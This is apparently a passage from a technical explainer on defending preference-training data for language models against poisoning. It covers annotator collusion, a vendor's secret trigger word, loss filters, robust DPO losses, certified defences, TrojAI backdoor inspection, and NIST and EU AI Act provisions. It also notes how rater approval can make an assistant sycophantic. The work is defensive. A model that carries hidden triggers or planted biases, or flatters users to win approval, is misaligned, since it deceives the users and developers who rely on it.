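| Safety comparisons for a language model, 0.3% flipped | No significant effect | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| Simulated robots | Little effect in most cases | Little effect in most cases | Helped in Hopper and Walker, not in Reacher |
| Atari games | Generally ineffective | Limited, close to ALIBI | Limited, the most consistent |
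| Amazon reviews, 10% flipped | Not particularly effective | Not particularly effective | Promotion fell from 100% to about 60%, demotion to about 40% |

ALIBI did best overall but had no significant effect in the language model test, the setting closest to this pipeline. The loss filter probably failed on the safety data because that data contains near-identical responses. Once the attacker has flipped enough comparisons involving copies of the target, the honest labels on those copies are the ones with high loss.

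Pathmanathan and colleagues tested filters against poisoned DPO data. In image classifiers, a backdoor trigger produces a strong signal in the last layer, which separates poisoned samples from clean ones. They found no such separation in language models, even with 5% of the data poisoned and the backdoor fully installed. When they grouped the training pairs by last-layer gradient, the poisoned pairs were spread across the groups, and the few groups made up mostly of poisoned pairs contained between one and five pairs each. Removing the 10% of pairs with the highest loss missed most of the poison for all three ways of choosing which pairs to poison. Only removing low-loss pairs caught much of it, and an attacker could avoid that filter by choosing pairs at random.

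Both studies tested filters that ignore who made each comparison, so their results are not evidence against auditing annotators. They also tested a limited set of methods borrowed from other kinds of data. Still, their results agree with other research on subtle attacks. NIST reports that cleaning training data works better when the attacker controls a large share of it, so an attacker can poison less data and accept a weaker effect to lower the chance of detection. NIST also cites a result that it is impossible in general to defend against subpopulation poisoning, the class closest to the phone annotator's attack.

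### What filters cost honest minorities

A filter that removes unusual opinions also removes those of honest annotators. If every pair in the dataset split the same way, an agreement rate of 72.6% would mean that about 16% of honest labels went against the majority. In this pipeline, that is around 16,000 labels, while ten colluders contribute 5,000. A filter that drops 10% of the data discards at least 5,000 honest labels, even if it catches every poisoned one. If it catches only 60% of the poisoned labels, it discards 7,000 honest labels and leaves 2,000 poisoned ones.

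Losing minority labels changes what the trained model does. In the earlier example, annotators favoured response A over B by 80 to 20, and with $\beta$ at 0.5 the trained model gave B about 6% of the time. If the developer replaces individual labels with majority votes of three, A wins 89.6% of the votes, the reward gap rises from 1.39 to 2.15, and the model gives B only 1.3% of the time. A loss filter that removed half of the votes for B would have nearly the same effect.

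The people who lose out are unlikely to be a random sample. They may be speakers of a regional dialect, patients who want more cautious medical answers, or members of a religion that few annotators share. The minority may also be right. If most raters enjoy flattery, those who mark it down are the outliers, and a filter that discards their ratings makes the assistant more sycophantic even without an attacker.

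A developer can reduce this harm by checking the account behind an unusual label. Fifty accounts with the same odd preference are suspicious if they share a device, but if they are unconnected, they probably belong to people with a minority view, and their labels should stay. This rule will miss attackers who keep their accounts separate, a risk the developer has to weigh against silencing honest people.

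### Losses that allow for wrong labels

Another approach keeps all the data and changes the training loss. In *Provably Robust DPO* (2024), Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan assume that each label flips independently with the same probability $q$, below one half, and that the developer knows $q$. If $\ell(A \succ B)$ is the ordinary DPO loss when the label says A beat B, the corrected loss is

$$\ell_q(A \succ B) = \frac{(1-q)\,\ell(A \succ B) - q\,\ell(B \succ A)}{1-2q}$$

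The subtraction cancels the effect of the flipped labels on average. A true label for A appears correctly with probability $1-q$ and flipped with probability $q$. When we average the corrected loss over the two cases, the terms in $\ell(B \succ A)$ cancel and exactly $\ell(A \succ B)$ remains. Under further assumptions about the model and the data, the trained policy falls short of the best one by an amount of order

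$$\frac{1}{1-2q}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

where $d$ is the number of parameters and $n$ the number of pairs. Noise of 5% raises the bound by a factor of 1.1, and noise of 40% raises it by a factor of 5. More data can make up for either.

This is a strong guarantee against careless clicking, but an attacker doesn't choose labels at random. In the phone example, ten colluders raise the share of relevant pairs in which praise wins to 52.5%. A developer who expects 5% noise and applies the correction in effect replaces that share with

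$$\frac{0.525 - 0.05}{1 - 0.10} = 0.528$$

The correction increases the reward gap in favour of praise from 0.100 to 0.111. It assumes that noise has pulled every preference towards 50%, so it moves them all away from 50%, including the one the attackers created. It does the same to honest disagreement, turning an 80 to 20 split into 83 to 17.

*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal et al., 2024) drops the assumption that errors are random. The attacker may corrupt a fixed share of the preference pairs in any way, including by changing the responses. The method estimates a range of plausible rewards and looks for a policy that does well even under the pessimistic ones. Its guarantee assumes that rewards are linear in known features and that the honest data covers the relevant responses. Part of the possible error depends on the corrupted share, so collecting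 more data does not remove it if that share stays the same.

The guarantee also applies to the average reward over all prompts. A policy that loses at most 2% of the possible reward on average could still fail completely on the 1% of prompts that mention phones. Robust losses are therefore better suited to defending against attacks meant to ruin the whole model, which a developer would probably notice anyway from falling performance. Their guarantee is much weaker against a narrow bias or a secret trigger.

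### Guarantees for a given number of poisoned samples

Certified methods limit how much any set of up to $k$ poisoned samples can change the result, whatever those samples look like. NIST lists several, including Deep Partition Aggregation, which splits the training data into separate parts, trains a model on each and combines the models' predictions by vote.

In this pipeline, the developer should split the data by annotator. If the 500 labels from one person were scattered across all the parts, she could corrupt every model. Suppose instead that the developer forms 25 groups of eight annotators and trains one reward model on each group's 4,000 comparisons. One annotator can then corrupt only one of the 25 models. If $n_A$ models prefer response A and $n_B$ prefer B, no $k$ annotators can overturn the majority for A as long as

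$$n_A - n_B > 2k$$

A vote of 20 to 5 is safe against any seven annotators. To be safe against ten colluding annotators in ten different groups, the vote must be at least 23 to 2. The guarantee covers backdoors because it holds however a corrupted model casts its one vote. It does not hold against the vendor, because the vendor's prompts go to every group.

The guarantee is weaker for reinforcement learning, which needs scores as well as votes. Suppose each model gives a score between 0 and 1, and the scores are averaged. One annotator can raise the average for one response by 0.04 and lower it for another by 0.04, which changes the gap by at most 0.08. With $\beta$ at 0.1, this changes the odds between the two responses by a factor of at most $e^{0.8}$, or 2.2, at the optimum. Ten colluders can change the gap by 0.8 and the odds by a factor of about 3,000, so the limit is too loose to be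 useful. The method also reduces accuracy, since each model learns from only 4% of the data.

Differential privacy gives a different kind of certificate by adding randomness to training so that no single record has much influence on the outcome. If changing one record changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most $e^{\epsilon}$, changing $k$ records changes it by at most $e^{k\epsilon}$. An annotator with 500 labels could therefore change it by a factor of up to $e^{500\epsilon}$. Keeping that factor below 2 would require an $\epsilon$ of about 0.0014, which means adding a great deal of noise. Treating each annotator's whole batch as one record is more practical. With $\epsilon$ at 0.5 per annotator, one annotator can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most 1.65, and ten colluding annotators by at most 148. NIST warns that differentially private models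 may be less accurate.

Both methods follow the pattern of the threat model, giving useful limits for one annotator but very weak ones for ten. They are more valuable when combined with identity checks that make ten accounts hard to obtain.

### Inspecting the trained model

A developer who never sees the training data, for instance because they buy a finished model, has to look for the attack in the model itself. IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, funded work on this from 2020 through its TrojAI programme, and NIST ran a public leaderboard for detection methods. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main approaches.

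Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in a model's parameters without running any inputs through it. It is fast and works best on small models when the defender has a reference set of other models to compare. On large, complex models, the traces of a backdoor become too faint to detect. Trigger inversion searches for an input that sets off the hidden behaviour. Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions, especially as models grew, but it needs far more computation than weight analysis.

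Detecting backdoors in chat models remains unsolved, because there are too many possible inputs to search and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation. Reese and colleagues conclude that this makes traditional detection obsolete and computationally infeasible for large language models, and they call the situation a security crisis. Methods that worked on images often failed on text and needed substantial changes. Removing a backdoor without harming the model is also unsolved, so a defender who finds one cannot be sure that the repaired model is clean.

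They also found what they call natural trojans, which further complicate detection. Models often learn false shortcuts from clean data, such as associating cows with grass, and an attacker can exploit these much like a planted trigger. A detector may therefore flag a shortcut that nobody planted. This partly helps developers, because the same search can reveal ordinary safety flaws.

In this pipeline, inspection is most relevant to the vendor's secret word. The reward model is probably better to inspect than the language model because it is often smaller and the developer can train clean copies of it for comparison. Inspection would not help against the phone annotator, who planted no trigger. Asking a few hundred ordinary questions about phones would reveal her bias sooner than analysing the parameters. Reese and colleagues recommend combining careful data sourcing, checks on where models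 come from, filtering while the model is in use, and continuous monitoring, since no single safeguard is enough.

### Attack classes in guidance and law

NIST is preparing guidance that would connect AI attacks to the routine work of security departments. The Cyber AI Profile (IR 8596) applies NIST's voluntary Cybersecurity Framework, which many organisations already use, to AI. The draft has three focus areas: securing the components of AI systems, using AI for cyber defence and thwarting attacks that use AI. Poisoned feedback fits best under the first.

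NIST has not finished the Profile, so nobody can yet claim to comply with a final version. *Jana Farmer and Yusef Abutouq Cybersecurity Insight* reports that NIST released a preliminary draft on 16 December 2025, took comments until 30 January 2026 and planned to follow it with an initial public draft. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop*, by Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, summarises a January discussion of the draft. Three online working sessions followed in April and May. In November 2026, the status on NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, the project's page under its new name, was still "Reviewing Comments".

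A developer can use the existing framework now, because its six functions (govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover) suit the threat model. Listing the four attackers belongs under "identify", separating prompt writers from labellers under "protect", monitoring ratings by topic under "detect", and refitting without a suspect's labels under "recover".

The attack codes that such documents might cite are also changing. On 9 November 2026, Vassilev and colleagues published a draft of the next edition of NIST's taxonomy, SP 2400-102e2026, with comments due by 18 December. NIST (2026) describes the draft as focused on attacks on agents, with a new index for them alongside the general one. The 2025 edition remains the latest final version. A threat model that uses the taxonomy's codes should name the edition so that later readers know which definitions applied.

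The European Union has written attack classes into law. Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Its fifth paragraph lists data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality, and describes data poisoning as an attempt to manipulate the training data. Where appropriate, providers must have measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control such attacks.

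The paragraph opens with a duty to resist "unauthorised third parties". That phrase fits the phone annotator badly because the vendor hired her to label data. The later sentence on data poisoning does not limit who the attacker can be, so a provider is safer assuming it covers insiders. The Act does not mention preference labels, but they are part of the training data.

The fourth paragraph of Article 15 deals with feedback loops separately. If a system continues to learn after its release, the provider must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence its future inputs. This risk can arise without an attacker, for example when an assistant flatters users, earns their approval and then trains on it. A campaign to mark down accurate answers about vaccines starts with hostile ratings rather than biased outputs, so the paragraph on poisoning fits it better. But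 if the campaign succeeds and the assistant's worse answers shape later ratings, both paragraphs apply.

These duties cover only high-risk systems. A general chat assistant is not high-risk by default, but a system that uses the same model to screen job applicants normally is. Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk have a separate cybersecurity duty under Article 55, which does not name data poisoning.

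The EU's Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026 according to the National Law Review, postponed the high-risk rules, which were originally due to start in August 2026 and August 2027. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the sensitive areas that the Act lists, such as recruitment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate, such as medical devices. A provider that plans to sell such a system in 2028 may already be collecting its preference data, and it can't later add a record of who made each label.
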